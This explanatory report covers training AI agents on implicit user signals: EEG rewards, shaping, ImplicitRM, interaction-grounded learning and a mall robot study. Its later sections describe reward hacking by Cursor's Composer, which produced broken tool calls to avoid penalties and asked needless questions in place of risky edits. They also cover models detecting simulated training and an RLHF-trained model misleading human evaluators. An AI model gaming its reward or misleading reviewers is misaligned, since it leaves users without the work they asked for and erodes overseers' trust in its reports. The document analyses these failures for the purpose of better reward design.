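A direct comparison of ratings and brain signals appeared in two versions within a few months, which drew different conclusions from the same data. The preprint, *Neuroadaptive Haptics* (Gehrke, Koselevs and colleagues, 2025), describes an agent that tried to find which feedback in a virtual-reality system felt most consistent with the real world. Participants wore a glove and an EEG cap while they picked up virtual objects. Each object changed colour when grabbed, and the system could add a sound, a vibration, both or neither.

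Each person first rated 140 grabs on a slider, and these ratings were the labels for training that person's decoder. The decoder used about half a second of EEG after each grab to estimate whether the sensation had matched the person's expectations, and was right 70 per cent of the time. Each person then completed two more sessions, one with their ratings as the reward and the other with the decoder's output. The agent treated the task as a bandit problem and stopped once it had chosen the same option five times in a row.

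Eight people completed both sessions. The agent settled on the person's originally highest-rated option in three cases when it learned from ratings and in two when it learned from EEG. Choosing among the four options at random would give two correct choices on average.

*Neuroadaptive haptics* (2025), the journal version, reports unstable behaviour with both kinds of reward and calls the agent's performance poor. The preprint's abstract instead calls performance comparable across the two sources and suggests that brain signals can effectively guide personalisation. The journal version's assessment is much better supported, since performance was comparable mainly in that neither source clearly beat guessing.

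The average number of choices before the agent stopped was also identical, but this is weak evidence that the signals were equally good. The difference varied so much between people that the researchers could not establish equivalence to within five choices. The agent's design may also have fixed much of the timing, because the agent began by choosing at random and gradually did so less often. If the software applied the published formula at every step, random choices became rare after about 22 steps. Five identical choices would then end the session at around step 26 or 27, regardless of the reward. Several runs did stop after 25 to 30 steps.

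Explicit ratings also gave poor results, so the EEG is probably not the only cause. *Neuroadaptive haptics* reports that in the original rating session, scores for two of the options drifted upwards over time. The slider also started in the middle each time, which may have drawn ratings towards the centre. The "correct" option was therefore uncertain for some people, and that uncertainty would carry over to a decoder trained on their ratings.

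Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) also measures brain activity, by tracking changes in blood flow. Researchers have used it to adjust the intensity of a virtual-reality horror experience. The study in the journal article used EEG instead because fNIRS lags several seconds behind the brain's processing. If an assistant acted every second, it would have taken several more actions by the time the reading changed, and it would be unclear which action to credit. The delay matters less for slower changes, such as mental effort over several minutes.

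Less mental effort is not always better for the user. If she wants to learn to deal with the tax office herself, she will have to think, but an agent rewarded for reducing her effort would get more reward by filling in the form for her.

### Rewarding a change of state

If a decoder estimates the user's comfort on a scale from 0 to 1, rewarding that estimate directly would give the assistant credit when the user was already in a good mood. A developer might instead reward the *state shift*, the change in the user's estimated state from before an action to after it.

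Her comfort starts at 0.6. The assistant tells her, wrongly, that she owes a large fine, and it falls to 0.2. The assistant then corrects itself, and it rises to 0.7. If every change counts, the total reward is

(0.2 − 0.6) + (0.7 − 0.2) = −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1

The middle value cancels, leaving her final comfort minus her initial comfort. A calm conversation that raised her comfort straight from 0.6 to 0.7 would also earn 0.1.

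Now suppose the developer counts only improvements, perhaps so as not to punish the assistant for bad news it has to deliver. The false alarm earns 0.5 and the calm conversation still earns 0.1. In general,

sum of improvements = final comfort − initial comfort + sum of declines

Whenever the assistant causes a decline, it earns the same amount as extra reward once the user recovers. Each cycle from 0.7 down to 0.2 and back earns another 0.5, so an assistant that maximises this reward would keep upsetting and relieving her for as long as she stayed.

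The second rule also turns measurement noise into reward. If her comfort never changes but each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the apparent improvements average about 0.056 per step, or 5.6 over 100 steps. An agent could increase its reward just by making the conversation longer. When all changes count, the errors in between cancel and only those in the first and last readings remain.

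Neither rule identifies what caused a change. If an email about a refund arrives while the user is reading, the assistant gets the credit for her relief. Correcting for this would require estimating how her comfort would have changed if the assistant had done nothing.

The cancellation is the basis of *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. They asked when a developer can add an extra reward to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Their answer was to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

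F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose Φ is the user's comfort, γ is 0.9, and the potential is set to zero once the conversation ends. The false alarm then produces extra rewards of −0.42, 0.43 and, at the end, −0.70. Discounting the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.81 gives

−0.42 + 0.387 − 0.567 = −0.6

A conversation in which her comfort stayed at 0.6 throughout would also give a total of −0.6. The total is always the negative of the initial potential, which the assistant cannot affect, so the extra reward can't make a false alarm worthwhile.

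The guarantee holds only if the potential depends on the state alone and the shaping formula uses the same discount factor as the agent. The potential must also be zero at the end, or the shaping reward will favour some endings over others. The guarantee fails if only improvements are counted, or if the agent is trained as a bandit, because a bandit never counts the later terms that cancel the first one. The extra reward that Xu and colleagues derived from EEG doesn't have the required form either, because it depends on the move as well as the position. It can therefore change which behaviour is best, so its weight has to shrink for the game's own reward to prevail.

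Because shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged, it cannot make the user's comfort a goal. If comfort is the only thing the developer measures, there is no ordinary reward to add the shaping to, and every policy earns the same total. Xu and colleagues mention another practical limit: developers typically have to specify the potential in advance.

A developer who wants the user's comfort to count could omit the final reset to zero and, with no discounting, reward the net change of 0.1. The assistant would then gain no extra reward by upsetting the user and then relieving her. It would still be rewarded for anything that raises the last reading, whether it solved her tax problem, steered her mood or ended the conversation while she happened to be smiling.

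## Estimating satisfaction from incomplete and biased signals

A reward based on visible reactions misses users who are satisfied but silent, and it misses more of them for some kinds of answer than for others. Researchers have tried to estimate satisfaction despite these gaps by modelling who reacts or by inferring what each reaction means.

### Good answers that few people copy

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as copying a chatbot's answer. They treat a copy as the product of two hidden quantities:

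Y = Y* · T

Y is 1 if the user copied the answer and 0 otherwise. Y* is 1 if the answer satisfied her. T is 1 if she was ready to act on her satisfaction, perhaps because she was collecting facts for a document. A copy appears in the log only when Y* and T are both 1. The feedback propensity is the probability that T is 1.

Suppose an assistant's factual answers please 60 per cent of users, and half of those users copy them. Its conversational answers, such as advice about a family quarrel, please 80 per cent of users, but only 5 per cent of those users copy them. Users then copy 30 per cent of the factual answers and 4 per cent of the conversational ones. An assistant trained with copying as its reward would learn to give factual answers where it could, even though the conversational ones please more users.

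The developer can't fix this by treating every uncopied answer as a failure, because many of them pleased the user. If p is the chance that an answer pleases the user and t is the feedback propensity, the chance that an *uncopied* answer pleased her is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

This is 43 per cent for the factual answers and 79 per cent for the conversational ones. Statisticians have methods for learning from data with positive examples but no definite negative ones, but they usually assume that every unlabelled example has the same chance of being positive, which is false here.

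### Four groups and two estimators

Wang, Yang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM, a method that divides answers into four groups. The table shows how many of every 100 answers in the example would fall into each group, assuming satisfaction and readiness to act are independent.

| Group | Satisfied? | Ready to act? | Copied? | Factual | Conversational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30 | 4 |
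| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 20 | 1 |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 30 | 76 |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 20 | 19 |

Only the first group is visible in the log. The other three all look like silence.

ImplicitRM trains two small neural networks, one to estimate p and the other to estimate t. Both take a language model's numerical summary of the question and answer as input. In each round of training, the software uses the current estimates to calculate how likely each answer is to belong to each group, then uses those probabilities as labels. A copied answer counts as fully positive, while an uncopied factual answer with p = 0.6 and t = 0.5 counts as 43 per cent positive and 57 per cent negative. The software adjusts the first network towards these labels and the second towards corresponding labels for readiness to act, then repeats the process with the new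 estimates. After training, the network that estimates p serves as the reward model.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of rated answers, using the ratings to simulate which answers users would copy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained. The naive method treats every uncopied answer as bad.

| Dataset | Naive | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
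|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

They also used the reward models from the last dataset to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests. On the HarmBench test, one of the chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, responded safely 92.6 per cent of the time when trained with ImplicitRM's rewards, compared with 83.8 per cent with the naive rewards and 90.6 per cent with the best rival's.

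### Is the estimate unbiased?

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they could observe satisfaction directly. But the proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct. The software calculates those probabilities from its own estimates of p and t, so the guarantee holds only if those estimates are already correct.

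The copy rate alone doesn't determine the satisfaction rate p, because it measures only the product of p and t, the probability that a satisfied user copies the answer. A copy rate of 30 per cent is consistent with p = 0.6 and t = 0.5, with p = 0.5 and t = 0.6, or with p = 0.3 and t = 1. If the training loop starts from any of these pairs, it leaves the pair unchanged. With p = 0.5 and t = 0.6, the 30 per cent of answers that users copied count as positive, and the other 70 per cent each count as 2/7 positive. The average is 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5, the same as the starting value of p.

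The loop's final estimates therefore depend on its starting estimates. If both start at 50 per cent and the software handles the two types of answer separately, the formulas treat p and t identically, so both end at the square root of the copy rate. Estimated satisfaction is then 55 per cent for factual answers and 20 per cent for conversational ones, which is still the wrong order. A neural network shares information between similar answers and may reach different estimates, but the objective does not force it to find the true values of p and t.

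If the developer knew that propensity depended only on the type of answer, she could at least compare answers of the same type by how often people copied them. To compare answers of different types, she would need some direct evidence of satisfaction, such as ratings from a random sample of users.

The experiments do not settle the matter, because the simulated logs look just as they would if all answers had the same propensity. To simulate copies, Wang, Yang and colleagues set T to 1 for every good answer, and to 1 with a probability of one half for every bad answer. They then hid the feedback on randomly chosen good answers until the desired share of good answers still had copies. This conflicts with the proof's assumption that T is independent of satisfaction for a given question and answer. The mismatch is harmless in itself because a bad answer never produces a copy, whatever its T.

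The main weakness of the test is that, in the simulation as described, every good answer was equally likely to be copied, so the reversal in the example could not occur. When Wang, Yang and colleagues stopped the propensity estimator from learning, R² on HelpSteer fell by 30 per cent, which they take as evidence that propensities vary. A simpler explanation is that the frozen estimator had the wrong overall level of propensity.

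R² also makes the naive method look worse than it may be. Suppose half of all answers are good, and users copy a tenth of the good ones. A naive model that ranked every answer correctly would predict 0.1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, and its R² would be −0.62 because its rewards were too small. The chat-model results are more persuasive because the training algorithm there compares several responses to the same prompt and rescales their rewards, so a constant factor would mostly cancel out. The improvement in safety therefore suggests that ImplicitRM also ranked responses better.

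Finally, the equation assumes that a copy always means satisfaction. Wang, Yang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as an exception. A user might also copy a bad answer to show a colleague how bad it was.

### Inferring what a signal means

*Interaction-grounded learning* (IGL) drops that last assumption. The software learns whether a sigh or a click is good or bad from how the signals change when the agent acts differently, so the developer does not have to decide in advance. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea, motivated by devices such as prosthetic arms and smart speakers, whose users may signal approval in their own ways.

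In each round, the agent sees a context, takes an action and observes some feedback, but never the reward, which is either 0 or 1. The method makes three assumptions:

- The feedback contains information about the reward.
- Once the reward is known, the feedback does not depend on the context or the action. A user who is pleased reacts in the same way whatever pleased her.
- Actions chosen at random seldom succeed.

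The software learns a policy π together with a decoder ψ, which converts feedback into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. It looks for the pair that makes the average decoded reward under π exceed that under random actions by as much as possible. Under the second assumption, this difference equals

(V(π) − V(random)) × (average ψ after successes − average ψ after failures)

where V is the true success rate.

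Suppose a smart speaker chooses one of ten playlists, only one of which suits the user's mood. The user says "mm" if the choice is right and "okay" if it is wrong. Random choices succeed 10 per cent of the time. If the decoder treats "mm" as good and the policy always picks the right playlist, the policy's average decoded reward exceeds that of random choice by (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. If the decoder has the meanings reversed and the policy always picks a wrong playlist, the difference is (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. Maximizing the difference therefore favours the correct interpretation. With only two playlists, random choices would succeed half the time and both differences would be 0.5, so this method could not distinguish the two interpretations.

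Xie and colleagues tested the method with handwritten digits. The software named the digit in a picture, then received a picture of a 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong, without being told which was which. After 60,000 examples it named 82.2 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 85.6 per cent for a bandit that received the actual reward.

The software could have solved this version by sorting the feedback pictures into two groups, so Xie and colleagues also describe ten versions in which sorting fails. In the version for the digit 7, a correct answer produces a picture of a 7 and a wrong answer produces a picture of any other digit. When the software guesses at random, each digit appears a tenth of the time in all ten versions, so the software can identify the digit that means success only from the link between its answers and the pictures that follow.

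The second assumption is often false. If a screen shows a person a number, for instance, her EEG reflects both the number and whether it was the one she wanted. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) extends the method to feedback that also contains information about the action.

### Users who signal differently

Another extension, IGL-P, allows the meaning of a signal to differ between users. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of a dog that wags its tail because it is excited about dinner, while a cat may do so because it is annoyed. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each user expresses satisfaction, indifference and dissatisfaction consistently across all content, but that users may differ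 in how they express them.

Under that assumption, a user's reaction can reveal which item she saw only by revealing how she felt about it. IGL-P therefore trains a model to guess the item from the user and her reaction. It infers that she was not indifferent if

P(item | reaction, user) > 2 × P(item | user)

The factor of two comes from assuming that the user is indifferent to randomly chosen items more than half the time. Learning that she was indifferent rules out the items she would have reacted to. Those items have less than half of the total probability, so ruling them out can at most double the probability of any other item.

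For example, suppose a system shows ten pictures equally often, and the user clicks only on the one of a lake. When she clicks, the probability that she was shown the lake rises from 10 to 100 per cent, so the software treats the click as meaningful. When she does not click, the probability that she was shown any particular one of the other pictures rises only to about 11 per cent, so the software treats the lack of a click as indifference. If she liked and clicked on five of the ten pictures, a click would raise the probability of each of those five to only 20 per cent, and the software would wrongly treat her clicks as indifference too.

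This rule detects strong reactions but does not distinguish good ones from bad. Maghakian and colleagues found that a version with only two states, indifferent and satisfied, sometimes maximised obviously negative reactions. The three-state version needs one definitely negative signal, such as a press of the dislike button. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula in which indifference earns 0, a strong reaction with a dislike earns −1, and any other strong reaction earns a fraction set by the developer. That fraction is meant to equal the share of dissatisfied reactions that include a dislike. If dissatisfied users rarely press the button, the other strong reactions include many unhappy ones and should earn less. In a simulation where dissatisfied users pressed dislike only 20 per cent of the time and otherwise skipped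 the item, the software still learned their preferences.

Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues also tested IGL-P on logged data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, which AIhub identifies as a Microsoft system for Windows. They compared it with the company's own policy, which used a hand-designed reward. The table shows the percentage changes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

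| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | +6.7 (−0.1 to +15.2) | +2.9 (−1.5 to +5.4) | +7.2 (−24.9 to +27.4) |
| Two states | +0.5 (−7.4 to +9.1) | −5.1 (−8.6 to −1.2) | +33.7 (+14.1 to +55.7) |

The three-state version did about as well as the hand-designed reward, which is useful if it saves years of tuning. But two of the researchers claim in an AIhub article that it produced fewer negative signals than the existing policy. These figures don't show that, because the best estimate is slightly *more* dislikes and the interval is wide. The case against simply rewarding clicks is stronger. In data from another period, the three-state version had about 30 per cent fewer dislikes than a policy trained on clicks, and slightly more clicks.

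All of these comparisons judge the method by clicks, likes and dislikes, although it was designed to infer satisfaction that those signals don't directly measure. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues call evaluation without direct evidence of satisfaction an open challenge, and suggest checking the inferred rewards against later events such as subscription renewals. They also acknowledge that real data violate another assumption, that each signal comes from only one state, since people sometimes click by accident.

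IGL-P would not solve the copying problem either, because a user's signals there depend on the content. The same satisfied user copies a factual answer but not a conversational one. Maghakian and colleagues say that learning is intractable if feedback can depend on the user and the content in arbitrary ways. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of variation to rule out, and may not be able to tell from the log whether that choice was correct.

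### A robot with three definitions of success

Instead of inferring satisfaction, a developer can choose a measurable outcome and accept that the choice will affect what the agent learns. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, compared three such outcomes in a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days, a 28-centimetre humanoid robot stood beside the floor map, gave directions and chatted with passers-by. It had six speaking styles, which combined a slow, normal or fast voice with concise or detailed answers. The researchers ran a separate trial with each of these rewards:

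- *User rating*: 1 if the visitor rated the conversation at least 6 out of 7 afterwards.
- *Conversation closure*: 1 if the conversation ended with a goodbye or thanks.
- *At least two turns*: 1 if the visitor answered the robot's greeting, the robot replied and the visitor spoke again.

The first is an explicit rating, and the other two are implicit signals. Three of the researchers, rather than the robot, watched for the implicit signals by video. They pressed "Success" or "Failure" after each conversation, and the majority decided the reward.

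The robot chose its style by *Thompson sampling*, a method for bandit problems that dates from 1933. For each style, the software keeps a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. The curve depends on two numbers, α and β, which often both start at 1. After a conversation with reward r, the software updates the numbers for the style it used:

α ← α + r  and  β ← β + (1 − r)

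Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. Before the next conversation, the software draws one random success rate from each style's curve and uses the style with the highest draw. A style with few trials has a wide curve and sometimes produces a high draw, so the robot tries it again. As evidence accumulates, the curves narrow and the robot mostly uses the styles that have worked.

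Each trial had 480 conversations. The first 30 were meant to include every style five times, and Thompson sampling chose the style for the other 450. The table shows how often the robot used each style, with that style's success rate in brackets. The two-turn trial has only 467 conversations because some data were missing.

| Style | User rating | Conversation closure | At least two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
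| Slow, concise | 44 (41%) | 96 (33%) | 198 (60%) |
| Slow, detailed | 39 (49%) | 9 (0%) | 8 (25%) |
| Normal, concise | 98 (63%) | 148 (39%) | 99 (56%) |
| Normal, detailed | 240 (61%) | 105 (36%) | 18 (50%) |
| Fast, concise | 16 (38%) | 114 (39%) | 27 (44%) |
| Fast, detailed | 43 (56%) | 8 (0%) | 117 (60%) |

Users gave the highest ratings to a normal voice, whether the answers were concise or detailed. The normal, concise style scored best on conversation closure, though three other styles were close behind. Two nearly opposite styles scored best on the two-turn reward, slow and concise or fast and detailed. Song and colleagues conclude that no style is best for every goal. They suggest that a slow, concise robot may make people feel less rushed, while a fast, detailed one gives them more to respond to.

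The closure trial shows how much early results can matter. "Normal and concise" succeeded in four of its first five conversations, and "slow and detailed" in none. If α and β started at 1, "slow and detailed" would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of beating "normal and concise" in the next draw. The robot used "slow and detailed" only four more times and "fast and detailed", which had also failed five times, three more times, without success in any of those conversations.

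Song and colleagues also ran about 450 conversations in which the robot used all six styles about equally often. The fast styles did best on all three measures. Fast and concise came first for ratings (74 per cent) and closure (50 per cent, against 47 per cent for fast and detailed), and fast and detailed came first for two turns (76 per cent). Most of these conversations took place on holidays and most of the others on weekdays, so Song and colleagues do not consider the two sets comparable. But the evenly allocated conversations seem to give a fairer comparison of the *rewards* because, judging by the counts, the researchers probably scored the same conversations on all three. The three separate trials had different visitors, which may explain some of the differences between the learned styles.

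The rewards sometimes produced different rankings even when allocation was equal. The normal and concise style ranked third by ratings but last by closure. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that the choice of reward matters, but it is weak evidence about which style a mall should use.

The same caution applies to evidence about which style suits which situation. Song and colleagues tested whether crowds, companions, requests for directions and visitors' motives affected success. Of the 114 effects they estimated across the three rewards, ten were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, when about six would be expected by chance if none were real.

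### Why one user's data is rarely enough

Small differences between versions of an agent take a great deal of data to detect. If two versions have true acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, the number of observations needed for each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to the usual standards, a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as much data.

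| Change in acceptance | Observations per version | Time for one user with ten drafts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 35% | 326 | 65 days |
| 25% to 30% | about 1,250 | 8 months |
| 25% to 25.5% | about 118,500 | 65 years |

The last column covers both versions. An editor with Cursor's traffic could collect the data for the last row in minutes. An assistant with only one user could learn only her strongest preferences, such as a dislike of exclamation marks, and her taste might change before it had learned the rest. These figures are also optimistic because her reactions aren't fully independent. Ten drafts in one email thread may all succeed or fail for the same reason.

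The robot faced the same limit. To tell a closure rate of 39 per cent from one of 36 per cent, it would have needed about 4,100 conversations with each style, but it had only 148 with one and 105 with the other. Thompson sampling can be useful without telling such similar styles apart, because choosing the slightly worse one makes little difference to the results. But the style it favoured after 480 conversations may not be the best.

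A developer can get more data by pooling users, as long as their signals mean the same thing. IGL-P partly relaxes this condition, but it still needs data from which to learn how people signal. In the tests by Maghakian and colleagues, each user gave feedback only once, so the software could not have learned an individual's habits from her own history. Instead, it shared an interpretation of signals across people with similar recorded characteristics. It would still misinterpret the signals of a user who reacts differently from others like her.

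## How agents game behavioural rewards

A reward can rank an agent's existing actions fairly well and still fail once training begins, because training favours whatever earns the most reward. If every draft a user sends counts as a success, a phone assistant might learn to answer most messages with "OK". Many people would send that, though it would save them almost no typing. This is proxy gaming, which machine-learning researchers usually call *reward hacking*. *The Missing Half* (2026) describes it as exploiting unintended shortcuts to earn reward without meeting the designer's real aims.

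Proxy gaming can improve only the log, without changing the user or the replies she wants. User manipulation also raises the proxy, but by changing what she believes, feels, does or wants. For example, an assistant would be manipulating her if it made her doubt her own wording so that she sent more of its drafts.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor described two cases in which its coding agent, Composer, gamed its reward while people were using it. Composer carries out whole requests by reading files, running commands and editing code, whereas Cursor Tab only suggests the next edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions.

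Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version of the model. Cursor's software converts the users' reactions into rewards and calculates how to adjust the model's weights. The company then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark of coding tasks, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being updated. Jackson and colleagues say older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

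The reward formula is unpublished, but part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around the model. The first is the "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's replies and judges whether she was satisfied. If she pastes in an error report, the agent probably failed, and if she moves on to the next feature, it probably succeeded.

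Jackson and colleagues report similar measures for Composer 1.5, from tests that divided users between versions. Edits that persisted in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency, the time users spend waiting, fell by 10.3 per cent. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures resemble the signals that Composer learns from, so they would probably improve whether the agent was helping more or gaming the reward. Latency is less closely tied to those signals, but it could also fall because the agent attempts less.

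### Broken tool calls

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to call a tool in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. (Cursor has not published the real values.) If the chance of success is p, a valid attempt earns on average

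p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

In a simple policy gradient, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, because it adds nothing to the update. The agent therefore does better by making a broken call whenever p is below one half.

| Action | Task with a 90% chance of success | Task with a 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Valid attempt | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Broken call, discarded | 0 | 0 |
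| Broken call, counted as a failure | −1 | −1 |

Composer need not have planned to break the calls, though Jackson and colleagues write that it did so deliberately. Training never used broken calls, so it never rewarded them directly. It made failed attempts less probable, and because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, the alternatives, including broken calls, became more probable.

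Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. With a penalty of −0.5, a broken call would still score better on average than a valid attempt at any task with less than a 25 per cent chance of success. A penalty of −1 would remove that advantage for every task. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the company discovered the exploit.

Other developers have had a similar problem with attempts that run too long. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers training in simulated coding sessions, discusses a proposal to leave such attempts out of the update. One group that tried this found that its model's outputs grew too quickly. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from leaving out the long attempts, and it kept them in.

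### Questions instead of edits

The second exploit involved the part of the reward that depends on edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues say that the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, and that the editing rate would have dropped steeply without intervention.

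They don't describe the quirk, but the same invented rewards show how the problem could arise. Suppose an edit has a 30 per cent chance of being right. Making the edit earns −0.4 on average, and asking a question earns 0. If the user's answer raises the chance to 45 per cent, the edit earns −0.1 on average, still less than the 0 for another question. The agent will keep asking until the chance passes 50 per cent, which may never happen on a difficult task. With a penalty of 0.2 for each question, the agent would ask the first time, because −0.2 is better than −0.4, and edit the second time, because −0.1 is better than −0.2. A much larger penalty would bring back hasty edits.

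Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. This makes sense for Tab because a programmer who gets no suggestion loses little and can keep typing, whereas someone who asks an agent to fix a bug still has the bug if the agent does nothing.

Cursor caught this exploit through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but it has not published the change. The Keep Rate alone would have been misleading. Suppose users make 100 requests, 60 routine and 40 risky, and keep 90 per cent of the routine edits and 40 per cent of the risky ones. If the agent attempts every request, users keep 54 + 16 = 70 edits, a rate of 70 per cent. If it answers every risky request with a question instead, users keep 54 of 60 edits. The rate rises to 90 per cent, but users get 16 fewer edits they wanted.

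Doing less can also be an improvement. In *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions*, GitHub reports that a November release showed 24.5 per cent fewer suggestions than the version it replaced, and that the acceptance rate rose by 26.5 per cent. If both changes are relative, users accepted about 4 per cent fewer suggestions in total (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.96). The rate at which they hid suggestions fell by 25.6 per cent, and some had complained earlier in the year that the feature interrupted too often. The acceptance rate alone could not show whether the agent had improved or had stopped attempting anything difficult, so it helps that GitHub also tracks how often suggestions appear and how often people hide them.

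### Brackets and padding

Rewarding acceptance can also favour trivial suggestions. Under the simple version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one −0.25, so the average reward is p − 0.25, where p is now the chance of acceptance. A closing bracket that programmers accept 90 per cent of the time earns an average of 0.65, while a useful function that they accept 40 per cent of the time earns 0.15. When the agent could offer either, training favours the bracket, even though accepting it takes one key press, the same as typing it.

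An obvious remedy is to multiply the reward by the suggestion's length in characters, n:

reward = n(p − 0.25)

| Suggestion | Length | Chance of acceptance | Reward without weighting | Reward weighted by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket | 1 | 90% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Useful function | 200 | 40% | 0.15 | 30 |
| The same function with needless comments | 300 | 38% | 0.13 | 39 |

The function now earns a much higher reward than the bracket, but the padded function earns more than either. The comments put off a few programmers, but the extra length more than makes up for this. Padding would stop increasing the reward only if acceptance fell to 35 per cent.

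The developer also has to apply the weight to rejections. If a 200-character suggestion received a reward of 150 when accepted but still received a penalty of only 0.25 when rejected, even a 1 per cent chance of acceptance would give a positive average reward, about 1.25. The agent would then offer long guesses almost all the time.

Acceptance rate can favour short suggestions, but GitHub has also had to deal with padding in Copilot. An early version trained with reinforcement learning produced overly long completions with too many comments. GitHub has not published that version's reward, so the cause may not have been a simple weight on length. The company responded by penalising unnecessary comments. Counting only the text that users keep would probably not have been enough, since users can easily leave a harmless comment in place.

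### The cheapest exploit for each signal

The table gives the easiest way to improve each of the other signals without helping the user. Most entries are inferences from how the rewards work, not reports of trained agents.

| Signal | Cheapest way to improve it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of suggestions | Suggest obvious fragments, or pad longer suggestions if length counts | Documented: GitHub observed padding and identified short suggestions as a risk |
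| Switching from voice to typing | Make the keyboard harder to reach | Reasoning only |
| Rephrasing a request | Say that the request is unsupported, so the user gives up | Reasoning, though Sano and colleagues thought that people tend to give up after such a message |
| The user's next message | Ask a harmless question, so the user answers it instead of complaining | Reasoning; Composer's documented use of questions exploited a reward for edits |
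| Inferred emotion | End the conversation while the user happens to be smiling | Reasoning only |

Flattering the user until she smiled would also improve the last signal, but it would change her feelings and so might count as manipulation.

### Do real users make gaming harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training creates more openings for gaming, because an agent can exploit any stage from data collection to the reward formula. The agent used the broken calls to exploit a rule about which data to keep, and the questions to exploit the formula. But the researchers argue that gaming is harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and object when the agent fails them, so each exploit in effect becomes "a bug report".

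In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says that models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulated environment and then try tricks to earn more reward. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes other odd habits that appeared in simulated training, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments and using only the terminal. Cursor's researchers had to watch for these habits and add rewards to discourage them. Live training at least exposes the agent to real users.

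But Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, so it doesn't help a developer who is unsure whether the reward does capture what users want. In both Composer cases, it did not. Cursor does not say that user complaints revealed either exploit. The rule that discarded broken calls may even have kept complaints out of training, since a user's angry reply to a discarded example could not lower its reward.

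The argument also requires users to notice the failure. Cursor's method for judging replies cannot distinguish a user who moves on because she missed a bug from one who moves on because the code works. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people miss such bugs. They trained a small coding model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. After training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The share of incorrect programs they approved rose by 18.3 points. Some of the programs passed every test a student wrote but failed on harder cases.

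The model had 7 billion parameters and is now old. The students were giving explicit judgements and were paid more for correct answers, so they had a reason to look for errors. A busy programmer may not have that reason, but one who uses the code for weeks has more chances to find the bug.

But she may find it too late to affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports studies in which developers using AI spent extra time fixing problems after their code had gone live. A Keep Rate measured over a longer interval could catch some of these problems. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as its agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

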